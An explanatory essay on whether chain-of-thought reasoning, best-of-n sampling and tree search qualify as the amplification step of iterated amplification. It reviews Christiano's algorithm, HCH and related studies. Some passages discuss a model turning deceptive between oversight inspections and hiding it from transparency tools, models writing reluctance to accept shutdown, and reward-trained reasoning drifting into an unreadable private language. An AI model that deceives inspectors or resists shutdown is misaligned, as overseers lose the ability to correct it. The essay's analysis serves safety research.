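# Chain-of-thought, inference-time search and agent scaffolds as the amplification step of iterated amplification

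## What iterated amplification asks of its amplification step

Iterated amplification, also called iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), is a proposed method for training AI systems on tasks that are too hard for people to demonstrate or judge. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), developed it between 2015 and 2018. The method alternates two steps. In the amplification step, an overseer, usually a person, answers a hard question with the help of many calls to the current model. This composite of overseer and model should answer better than a single call does. In the distillation step, the model learns to produce the slower composite's answers directly. The overseer then repeats both steps with the improved model.

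Today's language models also give better answers when they use more text or more calls on a question. A chain of thought is the working a model writes out before its final answer. A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by outcome-based reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought. This kind of training rewards a checkable final result regardless of the reasoning behind it. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one that a scorer rates highest, while tree search explores several continuations at each step and uses estimates of their value to decide which to extend. A scaffold is the program around a model that prompts it, gives it tools and passes text between calls or copies. Because these methods all improve a model's answers by running it for longer, some people say that amplification is already in use. Whether they are right depends on what the original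 proposal required of its amplification step besides better answers.

### Tasks without a training signal

A learning system needs a training signal, some measure of how well it is doing. A program can supply one for a game of Go, and a person can supply one for labelling photographs. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks for which neither can, such as setting economic policy, advancing science and managing the security of a large computer network. No single person can do such a task, or understand enough of it to grade a machine's attempt. Judging an attempt by its results can be slow, since a newly designed transit system might not yield a usable data point for ten years.

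Developers tend instead to reward something measurable that usually goes along with the real goal. User satisfaction, for example, is a fair proxy for benefit to society until a system optimises hard for it. At that point the system may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

Christiano and his colleagues proposed to build the missing signal out of smaller ones. According to OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a plain-language account of the same work, the person must be able to break a piece of the task into clear smaller pieces and to do very small pieces themselves. Someone defending a network could split the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and how the two might interact. The smallest pieces would be jobs such as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. Decomposition means splitting a question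 into subquestions whose answers combine into an answer to the whole, and nearly everything in the scheme depends on it.

### The 2018 algorithm

Christiano and colleagues write H for the human expert, X for the model in training, and Amplify^H(X) for the composite of H and several copies of X. When the composite answers a question, H thinks of a useful subquestion, a copy of X answers it, and this repeats until H writes an answer to the original question using the subanswers. Training runs four processes in parallel.

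1. The program samples a question Q, and H works through k subquestions with the help of X before giving an answer A. The program stores the whole exchange as a transcript, τ = (Q, Q1, A1, …, Qk, Ak, A).
2. A second model, H', learns from these transcripts to predict what H does, both the subquestions and the final answers.
3. H' takes H's place. The composite Amplify^H'(X) answers fresh questions and so produces pairs of questions and answers.
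4. X learns from those pairs by supervised learning: given Q, it should output A.

H' reduces the work the person has to do. It has to learn only how to split questions and combine answers, which should take far fewer examples than learning to solve the task. It also needs continual retraining, because the subanswers it receives change as X changes.

At first X answers at random, so H is effectively alone and can answer only the easiest questions. X learns to copy those answers. H can then use X to answer easy subquestions, which lets H answer slightly harder questions, and X learns those answers in turn. The training questions have to cover every subquestion H might ask as well as the questions of real interest, or X will not be able to help with those subquestions.

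One of the paper's own tasks shows the mechanism well. Take a permutation σ of 64 items, that is, a table that sends each item to an item, with no two items sharing a destination. Where does item x end up after 64 applications of the table? H knows one rule: 64 applications are 32 applications followed by another 32. So H asks a copy of X for σ^32(x) and receives y, asks a copy for σ^32(y) and receives z, and returns z. The same rule takes 32 down to 16, then to 8, 4, 2 and finally a single application, which H can look up. That makes six levels of splitting. (In the experiments the exponent stayed below 64, so five halvings were always enough. An odd exponent costs one extra lookup: σ^45(x) is σ applied once to σ^22(σ^22(x)).)

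Carrying out all six levels in full takes 2^6 = 64 lookups, the same number as following the table by hand, so splitting alone saves nothing here. Distillation reduces the work because once X has learned to give σ^32 in one call, H needs only two calls to get σ^64. During training, the composite never goes more than one level deep.

The drawback is that errors pass from each level to the next. Christiano and colleagues found that the composite was slightly less accurate at each level than X was at the level below, because it needs several right answers from X to produce one right answer. If X were right 98% of the time and its errors were independent, two chained calls would both be right about 96% of the time.

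### Five toy tasks and a hard-coded decomposer

The experiments covered five algorithmic puzzles. A short hand-written program served as H instead of a person. The last column shows how many times training queried it.

| Task | Question | How H splits it | Queries to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does x go after repeated applications of σ? | Halve the number of applications | 7,000 |
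| Sequential assignments | What is the value of variable x, defined through other variables? | Look up the definition, ask for the value of each variable in it | 6,000 |
| Union find | What label does the group containing x carry? | Find a vertex on the way to a labelled one, then ask about that vertex | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y in a directed graph? | Find the first vertex on the path, ask for the distance from there, add one | 24,000 |
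| Wildcard search | What do the values of f sum to over all inputs that match a pattern? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |

For comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained models on the true answers by supervised learning. Iterated amplification learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than supervised learning. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of labelled examples, while amplification needed tens of thousands of decomposition examples, by their rounded figure. Amplification took about twice the computation per question, because each training answer required between 3 and 10 calls to both X and H'.

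The scheme needed less work from the expert than supervised learning did, but more computation. The smaller figure, tens of thousands, counts only the demands on H. X still trained for slightly more steps than the supervised model, using answers produced by H' and copies of X.

The experiments provide only narrow evidence about amplification, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge. They chose puzzles with known solutions so that they could check the results, and they write that the work provides no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real tasks. The experiments do support the claim that training can stay stable when X learns from a target that changes as X changes, without true answers to the full questions.

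Two details of the set-up matter for judging later methods. First, H could ask certain "primitive" questions, such as where σ sends x, and always received the correct answer. The composite could therefore use outside facts, but it had no outside score for its final answers. Second, to find the first vertex on a shortest path, H asked a copy of X for one candidate and took another either from a second copy or at random from the neighbours of x. If both were valid, H asked for their distances and kept the closer one. Decomposition in the 2018 sense therefore already included drawing two proposals and choosing between them, with copies of X supplying the comparison under H's rules.

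### Amp(M) and HCH

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, gives a more general notation. Amp(M) is the procedure in which a human H answers a question with access to a model M. Imitative amplification repeatedly trains M to imitate Amp(M), and the 2018 algorithm is an instance of it. Hubinger adds that M can take H's place for a fixed fraction of the questions, or more often when it is confident, and he considers the procedure effectively the same. The overseer may therefore be a trusted model standing in for a person, which matters for current systems because people seldom direct the individual calls.

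With unlimited data, model size and training time, M would reach a fixed point, where consulting M no longer changes the answer that M would have given. Christiano calls this limit HCH, for "Humans consulting HCH". It is an idealised tree in which a person answers a question and may consult copies of themselves, who may consult further copies, and so on. The recursion is useful only if the people in it ask smaller questions than the ones they receive, because if they passed every question on unchanged, the tree would go on forever without producing an answer.

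Nobody will build HCH. It describes what the training aims at, and in that description the composite contains only human judgment. Hubinger therefore treats both the ability and the safety of imitative amplification as depending on the tree of people. If some problems can be solved only by flashes of insight that no such tree can reproduce, the trained model will not solve them either.

He also describes a variant in which M learns to maximise the approval of Amp(M) instead of imitating it, so that Amp(M) grades answers rather than demonstrating them. The limit of this variant is generally a different tree, in which people alternate with models trained to win approval, and Hubinger thinks a guarantee about such a tree would be quite difficult to produce.

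### Four tests

*Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique of the scheme, lists two assumptions about the amplification step. The first is that the step robustly preserves alignment, and the second is that at least some human experts can apply it repeatedly to reach arbitrarily high ability at the task. The four tests that follow cover both assumptions and add to them: gain, source of the standard, alignment preservation and inspectability. They are an interpretation of what Christiano, his co-authors and Hubinger rely on when they argue that the scheme could work, and another reader might choose different tests. They apply only to the amplification step, whereas "iterated amplification" still refers to a way of training. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), for example, describes it as building a training signal for a hard question out of answers to easier subquestions.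 A method that improves answers only at the moment of use could therefore pass all four tests and still be only half of the scheme, because it doesn't train a model on those answers.

The least demanding requirement is gain, which means that the composite must answer better than a single call to the same model. *Capability amplification* (Christiano, 2016) gives the example of a system that can supply the relevant facts but cannot combine them to say whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water. Someone asks it how to measure solubility, then how much salt dissolves in a litre (360 grams), then how much sugar (2 kilograms), and concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble. The amount of compute used hardly matters for this requirement. Christiano and colleagues note that ten copies which together do 10 per cent better than one copy already provide a useful training signal.

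A composite can fail to meet even this low requirement. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes the results of AI-assisted human oversight so far as promising but mixed, and cites CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques to help people evaluate AI output. CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but the team of person and AI did not outperform the AI alone, so adding a human overseer does not guarantee an improvement when the model is already the better judge.

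A stronger requirement is that amplification must produce gain at every round, not just at the start. Christiano calls a barrier to this an obstruction. An obstruction divides all possible policies into a lower and an upper class such that no amplification of any policy in the lower class is as good as any policy in the upper class. His example is a person who has never encountered calculus and has one day to produce a very good textbook on general relativity, with help from copies in the same position. Perhaps no copy can come to understand the subject within a day, in which case the understanding would have to be spread across many copies, none of whom grasps what the book explains. Christiano thought this was a hard problem. When a method raises a model's score today, the result shows gain at one level but doesn't show that the gain continues in later rounds.

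Iterated amplification differs from most machine learning in where its standard for a good answer comes from. In the 2018 paper, the standard is implicit in how H chooses subquestions and weighs the replies. X has no external objective, meaning a score that comes from outside the overseer's judgment, such as a won game, a passed test or the rating of a separate reward model. When H compares two transit designs by asking about cost, about risks and about which groups of riders each would serve badly, H decides what counts and by how much, and X is supposed to learn those value judgments along with the skill. Christiano and colleagues name this as the key difference from expert iteration, an otherwise very similar method in which a search procedure optimises a given score, as AlphaGo Zero's does in Go. They also concede that, given a true external measure of quality, nobody would need a person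 to propose the decomposition, and a machine could search for whatever scored best.

Passing this test depends on whether the way of splitting questions and combining answers traces back to the overseer. A person doesn't have to write each subquestion. The 2018 paper allows X to take over even the choice of subquestions once it is good enough, and H' makes most of the splits during training anyway. People could therefore disagree about whether a model passes if it learned to split problems from some mixture of human text and rewards for correct results.

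Alignment preservation requires a composite of aligned parts to be aligned as well, where "aligned" roughly means trying to do what the overseer wants. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano (2017) hopes that if we can improve a policy while preserving its alignment, repeating the process will lead to policies that are both very powerful and aligned. He says that using tree search to achieve a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment. Letting a policy "think longer" might preserve it, or even improve it, if the policy starts out close enough to aligned. Presumably this is because a strong search finds whatever satisfies the stated goal, including things nobody would want, whereas a well-intentioned agent that thinks longer can better act on its intentions. This argument relies on an analogy with a conscientious person, so it holds only to the extent that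 the policy resembles one.

This requirement has the weakest support of the four. The toy experiments could not test it, because a program that halves exponents has no intentions to preserve. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* objects that "preserve alignment" is not a valid concept. The objection has some force, because the phrase treats alignment as a quantity that a system carries from one round to the next, yet an assistant's good behaviour when scheduling meetings is little evidence of how it would behave in charge of a company. The number of calls adds another difficulty. If each call independently had a one in a thousand chance of acting against the overseer, a composite of 1,000 calls would contain at least one such act about 63 per cent of the time, and whether that mattered would depend on what the other calls could catch. Hubinger points to a different risk when he hopes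 that all the optimisation in HCH comes from the people in it and none from "memetic selection", in which ideas win out in the tree because they spread well between its members and not because they are sound.

The test is still useful, because we can ask whether anything in a given method pushes towards results that the overseer would reject. The answer differs a good deal between a person who asks for sub-estimates and a search that maximises a learned score.

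Inspectability means that an overseer can follow each step by which the composite reached its answer. The 2018 algorithm partly ensures this by design, because H has to read the subanswers to combine them, a separate copy of X answers each subquestion, and copies exchange information only through H. Ought (2022), a research organisation that worked on this approach under the name factored cognition, described the condition as reducing long tasks to short ones that are "independently meaningful". This is stricter than it may sound, because a line of working can be in good English and still mean nothing to a reader who lacks the rest of the page, or mean something other than it appears to.

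If a person can follow each step of a chain of thought, they can also grade each step. In an earlier comparison on mathematics problems, OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reported that feedback on every step led to significantly better performance than feedback on the result alone. It also described a benefit for alignment, which is that feedback on steps trains the model to follow a process that people have approved, whereas rewarding outcomes may reward an unaligned process.

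### What the scheme left opaque

Only the transcript of iterated amplification is legible, which is less than the method's reputation suggests. The transcript records a question, its subquestions, the subanswers and how H combined them. It covers only one level, because each subanswer comes from X, a neural network, with no account of how X arrived at it. H can unfold another level by putting the same subquestion to the composite, but the new subanswers are also unexplained outputs of X. This continues at every level until H reaches questions small enough to settle directly.

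A person would not read most of the transcripts. Once H' has learned to imitate H, it produces the splits that X learns from, and in realistic use these would far outnumber those a person made. A person could inspect any of them, but the scheme does not require it.

Christiano and colleagues write that the decomposition used to train the model X is "discarded as an artifact of training", and that the procedure X learns will generally not mirror it. X might instead solve the task with rules of thumb that treat the problem as a whole. They count this as a strength. People can often divide an interesting problem into parts, but solving the parts separately can be much less efficient than considering the whole problem at once, and a model tied to the human decomposition would inherit that inefficiency. Someone who reads the transcripts can therefore learn how the training answers were produced,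 but cannot infer from this how X computes its own answers.

Hubinger's versions of the scheme therefore add oversight of the model as a separate component. In the version with intermittent oversight, Amp(M) examines M for deceptive or otherwise catastrophic behaviour each time the training target changes. It uses adversarial attacks (inputs designed to provoke a failure) and transparency tools (methods for studying a network's internal workings). However, M may become deceptive between two inspections and hide this from the next one. The other version, relaxed adversarial training, makes the inspection part of the training, so M learns both to imitate Amp(M) and to lower the probability of catastrophe that Amp(M) assigns to it. This could steer M away from deception before any arises, but Hubinger warns that it could also overfit to the inspection and yield a model with obscured internals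 that passes without meeting the condition.

Under intermittent oversight, the overseer, Amp(M), inspects M whenever the target changes, so it is always at least as strong as any target M has learned to imitate. Hubinger does not think this is enough, because M may become stronger than its targets if it finds a more compact way of doing what they do, and even a weaker model might hide its deception from a stronger overseer. He thinks that which of the two has the advantage depends heavily on the transparency tools available to the overseer.

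## Does longer chain-of-thought reasoning qualify?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each one by reading the question and everything written so far. A chain of thought of 5,000 tokens is therefore 5,000 calls to the same model, each of which adds one token to the text. Standard models store intermediate results to save work, but they could recompute all of them from the text, so the text contains everything that one call passes to the next.

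Christiano described something close to this before reasoning models existed. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* gives the example of a policy that updates a "cognitive workspace", where applying the policy many times lets it "think longer" about an issue. *Capability amplification* contains a simpler version, in which one copy of a policy reads a problem and writes a hint, and a second copy uses the hint to respond. Christiano hoped that the two copies together would be smarter than one because they have twice as long to think, and because almost any hint should be better than none. In a chain of thought, the model writes and uses thousands of such hints instead of one.

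### One worker with a long page

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* distinguishes two ways of using many short calls to a worker H. In iteration, the calls run in sequence, and each receives the problem x, the number of calls remaining and the previous partial answer. With three calls this is

f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init"))),

where the innermost call runs first and leaves notes for the next. In recursion, a worker can put subquestions to other workers, who can put subquestions to others in turn, up to a limit on the total number of calls. Without that limit, recursion becomes HCH. A chain of thought is iteration, with the model as the worker.

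Ought's example of recursion is the product 351 × 5,019. The top-level worker asks for 300 × 5,019 and 50 × 5,019, receives 1,505,700 and 250,950, then asks for the sum of these two results and 5,019, and returns 1,761,669. The worker who computes 50 × 5,019 does not know what the result is for. A model that writes a chain of thought may produce the same lines of arithmetic, but it has the whole problem and all the earlier lines in its context when it writes each one.

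| In Amplify^H(X) | In a chain of thought |
|---|---|
| H chooses the next subquestion | The model writes the next line of working |
| A copy of X answers it without seeing the other subquestions | The same model answers it with the whole page in view |
| H reads the subanswers and gives the final answer | The model reads its own working and gives the final answer |

In a chain of thought, one model acts as both the overseer and the assistants. That alone doesn't disqualify the method as amplification, because in the 2018 algorithm a trained model, H', breaks most of the questions into subquestions. But H' learned to do this from an overseer's recorded decisions, and it remains separate from the copies of X whose answers it combines. A chain of thought has neither independent subquestions nor a separate judge.

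The lack of fresh copies in chain-of-thought reasoning matters most when the model makes a mistake. In iterated amplification, an overseer who doubts a subanswer can put the same subquestion to a fresh copy. When a model checks its own chain of thought, the mistake is already in its context, and it stays there because the model can only add text. Ought considered workspaces that allow edits and deletions, and argued that an amplification scheme has to increase reliability along with capability.

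A single long chain avoids a difficulty with HCH, where each person thinks only briefly, however much thinking the whole tree does. This is why Christiano doubted that people who each had one day and didn't know calculus could write a textbook on general relativity. A model can build up an understanding over its whole chain, limited by how much text it can read at once.

### The condition on thinking longer

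Christiano thought that letting a policy think longer might make it "both smarter and more aligned", provided it started "close enough to being aligned". By this he meant that the policy in some sense "wants" to be aligned.

He did not explain why this should work, but the reasoning is fairly easy to reconstruct. Suppose a manager asks an assistant to cut the company's travel costs. The assistant's first idea is to ban all flights. With more time, it realises that the sales staff have to visit clients and that the manager would hate to lose those clients, so it proposes something better. The extra thought helped because the assistant was comparing its ideas with what the manager wanted. An assistant that mainly wanted to impress the manager would use the extra time to find more impressive proposals.

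On this reading, thinking longer makes a policy better at whatever it was already trying to do, so the argument depends mostly on Christiano's "close enough" condition. He didn't say how to measure it. Short answers may not provide a measure either, since both assistants could have begun by suggesting a ban on flights.

### Human text and reward as standards

A developer can get a chain of thought from a model by asking it to work step by step. If the model has learned only to predict human text, it will imitate the worked solutions, notes and arguments that people have written. Its standard for a good next step is then roughly what a person would have written. A commenter under the LessWrong post *Paper: Large Language Models Can Self-improve* considered chain-of-thought models by far the most alignable of the plausible paths to general AI because they build in "a prior towards human-like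 cognition".

So a prompted chain comes fairly close to passing the test on the source of the standard, but human text isn't an overseer. H' learns from one chosen person who is trying to answer well, whereas a language model learns from a huge number of people, some of them careless or dishonest. Developers also give most current models some reward-based training before release, so a purely prompted chain is now mainly useful as a reference case.

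OpenAI trained o1, its first reasoning model, by reinforcement learning to produce a long chain of thought before it responds. When this kind of training is outcome-based, the model writes many chains, a checker grades the final answers, and training makes chains like the successful ones more likely. *o1 is a bad idea* points out that this rewards any pattern that leads to better answers. The model may come to reason better in the way its text suggests, or it may find subtle ways of prompting itself that happen to work, and it could in principle develop a private language.

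Some evidence suggests that the reward supplies part of the standard. According to *o1: a technical primer*, o1 improved a lot in subjects with checkable answers and hardly at all in more subjective ones such as creative writing. The primer also reports a finding by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at AI2, that models rewarded for verifiably correct answers learn to write phrases like "wait, let me check my work". These phrases come from human text, and a careful person might write them too, but the reward makes the model write them more often because they tend to precede correct answers.

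Such training does not necessarily teach good reasoning, even though it acts on the chain. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* initially expected it to amount to process-based supervision, in which people approve the steps, and therefore to be relatively safe. After an objection from another researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, its author withdrew this and concluded that more reinforcement learning on chains of thought would be bad news for safety. A commenter on the post repeatedly asked where the feedback comes from. A program can check some code and formal proofs, but there is no obvious equivalent for a summary of a book.

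In mathematics and programming, training a chain of thought on outcomes uses the kind of external objective that iterated amplification was designed to do without. Longer reasoning trained this way therefore fails this test at least in part. The extent depends on the rest of the training, because developers can also teach a model to work through written safety rules that a person chose.

### How far accuracy rises with length

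Longer reasoning clearly improves a model's answers on problems that suit it. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* cites OpenAI's finding that o1's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose linearly with the logarithm of the compute it used to answer. So if using ten times the compute raises accuracy by some number of points, raising it by the same number again takes a hundred times the original compute.

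Longer reasoning helps much less on factual questions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at higher settings, but its accuracy stayed almost the same on every task. On FRAMES, a set of questions that require several facts at once, GPT-5 and the smaller open model gpt-oss-20b gained 3 to 5 per cent between low and medium effort. They gained nothing more at high effort, although their chains more than doubled in length again. Two Gemini 2.5 models improved by over 6 per cent on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, when their budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens. Gemini's gains on FRAMES came largely because the smallest budgets cut its reasoning off before it had finished. For most of the 14 models in the study, longer reasoning did not reduce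 the share of made-up answers, and for some, such as GPT-5 mini, that share rose.

These results make sense if a chain of thought contains only what the model can already produce. The expert in the 2018 experiments could ask certain basic questions and always received a true answer. But a model that doesn't know when a minor politician was born won't learn the date by writing about the question at length, unless a scaffold lets it look the date up.

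Longer reasoning can also make answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks to find out when this happens. In one, the model reads that someone has an apple and an orange, then up to five irrelevant statements about probability, and must say how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little or no reasoning, but 85 to 90 per cent of the time with long reasoning. With five irrelevant statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70 per cent on its shortest chains to 30 per cent on its longest.

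Judging by the written chains, one cause may be that the models often considered the simple answer and then went back to the irrelevant material, as if they had to use everything in the question. Some also applied the solution of a famous puzzle to a question that merely resembled it. When a question mentioned the chance that two people in a room share a birthday and then asked how many rooms there were, models tended to work on the birthday problem. Adding more irrelevant text to such questions generally raised accuracy, presumably because it made the famous puzzle harder to recognise.

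In another task, the models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied mostly on hours of study, which correlated with actual grades at 0.73. With longer reasoning, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which sound relevant but were less predictive. Showing it 8 or 16 students with their actual grades largely corrected this.

Gema and colleagues varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In some runs they requested a particular reasoning budget. In others they let the model decide, collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length. In the second kind of run, a mistake may cause the long chain rather than result from it, because a model that has gone wrong keeps writing. On logic-grid puzzles, longer chains were associated with lower accuracy much more consistently when models chose the length. With requested budgets,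 Claude Opus 4's accuracy on those puzzles rose, fell and rose again. The fruit-counting result is stronger evidence that longer reasoning reduces accuracy, because Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell with length in both kinds of run.

The researchers chose these tasks because they expected longer reasoning to cause problems, and the same models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic tests however long they reasoned. OpenAI's o3 improved with longer reasoning when the distractions were pieces of Python code. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures may not apply to later models. The lasting result is that the gain from longer reasoning depends on the task and can be negative.

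Independent subquestions might prevent some of these failures. Christiano and colleagues wanted to apply amplification to questions about very large contexts, such as the main risks in a hundred-page design document. H would look only at small parts of the document as needed, and they hoped H would arrive at questions that depend on isolated facts. Someone answering "how many fruits are an apple and an orange?" in such a tree would never see the statements about probability. But H would first have to recognise that the statements were irrelevant, which the models failed to do.

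### Honesty, shutdown and slow thinking

The most favourable evidence on alignment concerns honesty. In *Think Before You Lie* (2026), models choose between an honest and a deceptive option, where honesty may have negative consequences. Models that had to answer at once chose honesty about 80 per cent of the time, and less often as the consequences got worse. Models that had to reason first were significantly more likely to choose honesty, and they generally became more honest the longer they reasoned. This pattern held across model families. It fits Christiano's hope well, because these models started out mostly honest and reasoning made them more so. We cannot infer from it how longer reasoning would affect a model that started out mostly dishonest.

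The results on shutdown are less uniform. Gema and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions about being switched off, for example to make way for a better assistant. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted shutdown in 60 per cent of its answers with little reasoning and 47 per cent with a lot. For o3, acceptance rose from 72 to 76 per cent, and for DeepSeek R1 it stayed at 71 to 72 per cent. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 tended to deny having any preference. With a large reasoning budget, it often described a reluctance to stop but questioned whether the feeling was real or simulated.

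The drop in Claude Sonnet 4's figure could mean that longer reasoning made it less aligned, or that the short answers were a trained reflex and the long ones were closer to how the model would behave. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, and it measures only what a model writes about shutdown, not what it does when someone tries to shut it down. Gema and colleagues also highlighted this set of questions because its trends were clear. The length of reasoning made little difference on most of their other safety questions.

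The largest comparison is in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026). As part of a study of 32 models, they tested ten that can either answer directly (fast mode) or write a chain of thought first (slow mode). They measured how often each model produced unsafe content in response to unsafe requests, and counted a slow-mode response as unsafe if either the chain or the final answer was unsafe. The table gives their results for four models on SorryBench, one of the study's five collections of requests.

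| Model | Fast mode | Slow mode, final answer only | Slow mode, chain or answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.79% | 11.48% | 15.63% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.03% | 13.30% | 21.88% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.47% | 9.25% | 15.43% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 14.92% | 9.12% | 12.31% |
| Average | 9.30% | 10.79% | 16.31% |

Slow thinking made Alibaba's three Qwen3 models considerably less safe by the researchers' measure, and Qwen3-32B's rate of unsafe output tripled. But much of the difference comes from unsafe material in the chain that did not reach the answer. Counting only final answers shrinks the average gap between the modes from 7 percentage points to 1.5, though all three Qwen3 models still do worse in slow mode. The right measure depends on who can read the chain and what they could do with it.

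OpenAI's GPT-OSS models showed the opposite effect. Under the strongest attacks in the study, slow thinking lowered their rate of unsafe responses by 9.5 to 35.2 percentage points, depending on the model and the collection of requests. Model families differed less under these attacks because slow thinking helped most models, by an average of 5.8 points across the study. Li and colleagues suggest that reflection gives a model a chance to recover after it starts towards a harmful response.

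Christiano's condition predicts differences between families, but these results don't confirm it. If a low rate in fast mode meant that a model was already close to aligned, slow thinking should have helped the Qwen3 models in the table more than GLM-4.5-Air, but the reverse happened. Perhaps refusing unsafe requests is too narrow a measure of alignment, or perhaps the developers' training of the slow mode matters more than the starting point. Thinking for longer will make a model consult safety rules more if it was trained to consult them in its chain of thought, but there is no particular reason to expect this if it was trained only to reach correct answers. Li and colleagues could not compare the developers' safety training directly, so their data can't settle which explanation is right.

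On present evidence, neither prompted nor rewarded chains of thought reliably preserve alignment. The argument that they do is stronger for prompted chains, because prompting doesn't select for success by any means. Most of the measurements are of rewarded chains, and the results vary by model and test.

### Reading a single long page

A chain of thought has two advantages over the transcripts of iterated amplification. It accompanies the answer the user receives, whereas the 2018 transcripts record how the system produced training answers. A patient reader can also read it from start to finish. Ought worried that in a large tree of workers, every step might look reasonable locally while the overall process went wrong, because nobody could see the whole tree. It proposed giving workers a way to examine all of it.

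However, the steps are much harder to check one at a time. An overseer can't hand a line such as "so it must be the second case" to a colleague as a separate question. A prompted chain at least tends to follow the conventions people use when they write out their working, which help a reader see where one step ends and the next begins.

Outcome-based training does not reward a model for keeping to those conventions. In the discussion of *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, one commenter attributes the odd digressions and changes of language in such chains to training that keeps whatever ended in a right answer, including the useless parts. Another reports that o1 reached the right answer with a wrong proof on nearly every problem of the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. If these informal observations of early reasoning models are accurate, the reward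 would have reinforced working that an overseer who followed every step would have rejected.

Even a readable chain of thought helps an overseer only if it reflects the computation behind the answer. Developers could also stop using text for the intermediate steps. The same post discusses Coconut, a method from Meta in which a model passes internal vectors from one step to the next. Such a model would still be thinking longer in Christiano's sense, but no person could read those steps.

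## Do best-of-n sampling and tree search qualify?

When a model samples several answers to a question, it generates each one independently, so a mistake in one answer cannot carry over to the next as it can between steps in a single long chain of thought. Best-of-n sampling and tree search then use a scorer to choose between the answers, and whether these methods count as amplification depends largely on what the scorer is.

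### The procedures and their scorers

Best-of-n sampling scores n complete answers and returns the highest-rated one. Tree search also scores unfinished answers. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) describes a simple version called step-level beam search.

1. The model writes K candidates for the first step of a solution.
2. The scorer rates them, and the program keeps the best b.
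3. The model continues each survivor in K/b different ways, which makes K candidates again.
4. The program repeats the scoring and continuing until all b paths reach an answer.

With K = 64 and b = 8, the program follows eight paths at a time and tries eight continuations of each. If K equals b, it discards nothing along the way and reduces to best-of-n sampling, as Joo and Klabjan (2026) point out in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*.

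Scoring a partial solution requires a forecast. An outcome value model estimates the chance that the solution will end in the right answer, while a process reward model rates whether the steps so far are correct. More kinds of scorer can be used on finished answers.

| Scorer | What earns a high score | Where the standard comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Every step follows the rules of a formal system | Outside the overseer, who chooses only the statement to prove |
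| Unit tests | The program gives the expected output on the tested inputs | Outside the overseer, unless the overseer wrote the tests |
| Learned reward model | The answer resembles answers that people or tests approved | Outside the overseer |
| Majority vote | Other samples reached the same answer | The model's own habits |
| The model as judge | The model prefers the answer when asked to compare | The overseer, if the judge is a trusted stand-in applying the overseer's criteria |

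Even if a reward model was trained on the overseer's own ratings, its score comes from outside the overseer's judgment, because the model scores answers the overseer never saw and may score them differently than the overseer would.

Best-of-n sampling can pass the test of where the standard comes from if the overseer compares the samples. The expert program made this kind of comparison in the 2018 shortest-path task when it chose between two candidate vertices.

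A proof checker fails this test even though it is the scorer least likely to be wrong. Christiano and colleagues designed amplification for tasks that have no such checker, so a method that relies on one may work very well without solving their problem.

### How much sampling can add

If each of n independent samples is right with probability p, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A model that is right 5% of the time therefore has about a 92% chance of producing at least one right answer in 50 samples.

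That calculation applies to a single problem, and average accuracy over many problems can mislead. Suppose a model solves each problem in one half of a set 10 per cent of the time and never solves any in the other half. Its average accuracy is also 5 per cent, but with 50 samples per problem it will solve just under 50 per cent of the set, and more samples will add almost nothing. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, call the unsolved part a blind spot. Language models give nearly every text some probability, so in practice a blind spot consists of problems whose correct answers are too rare to turn up in any feasible number of samples. It plays the same role as Christiano's obstruction because repetition can't overcome it.

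Even when the samples include a right answer, a selection method has to find it. In the example with p = 0.05, only two or three of the 50 answers are likely to be right. A proof checker would pick them out, but a majority vote would do so only if they agreed with each other more than the wrong ones did. As the number of samples grows, a vote converges on the model's most common answer. If the model gives the right answer 30 per cent of the time and one particular wrong answer 40 per cent of the time, a vote among 1,000 samples is almost never right, which is worse than taking a single sample. Voting also requires answers that can match, and two correct repairs to a program rarely match line for line.

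Sunkaraneni and colleagues measured how much of this potential an imperfect judge can recover. They use "amplification" more narrowly than Christiano, to mean raising a fixed model's success rate by repeated sampling and selection. In their main experiment, GPT-5.4 nano attempted each of the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified eight times. Critics could then reject individual patches, and further model calls compared the remaining patches in pairs. Hidden tests determined the final results but were not used for selection.

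| Problems | One attempt | Selected answer | Perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 67.0% | 76.4% | 79.0% |
| MATH, levels 4 and 5 (competition mathematics) | 48.8% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| miniF2F-hard (formal proof) | 19.5% | 25.0% | 32.3% |

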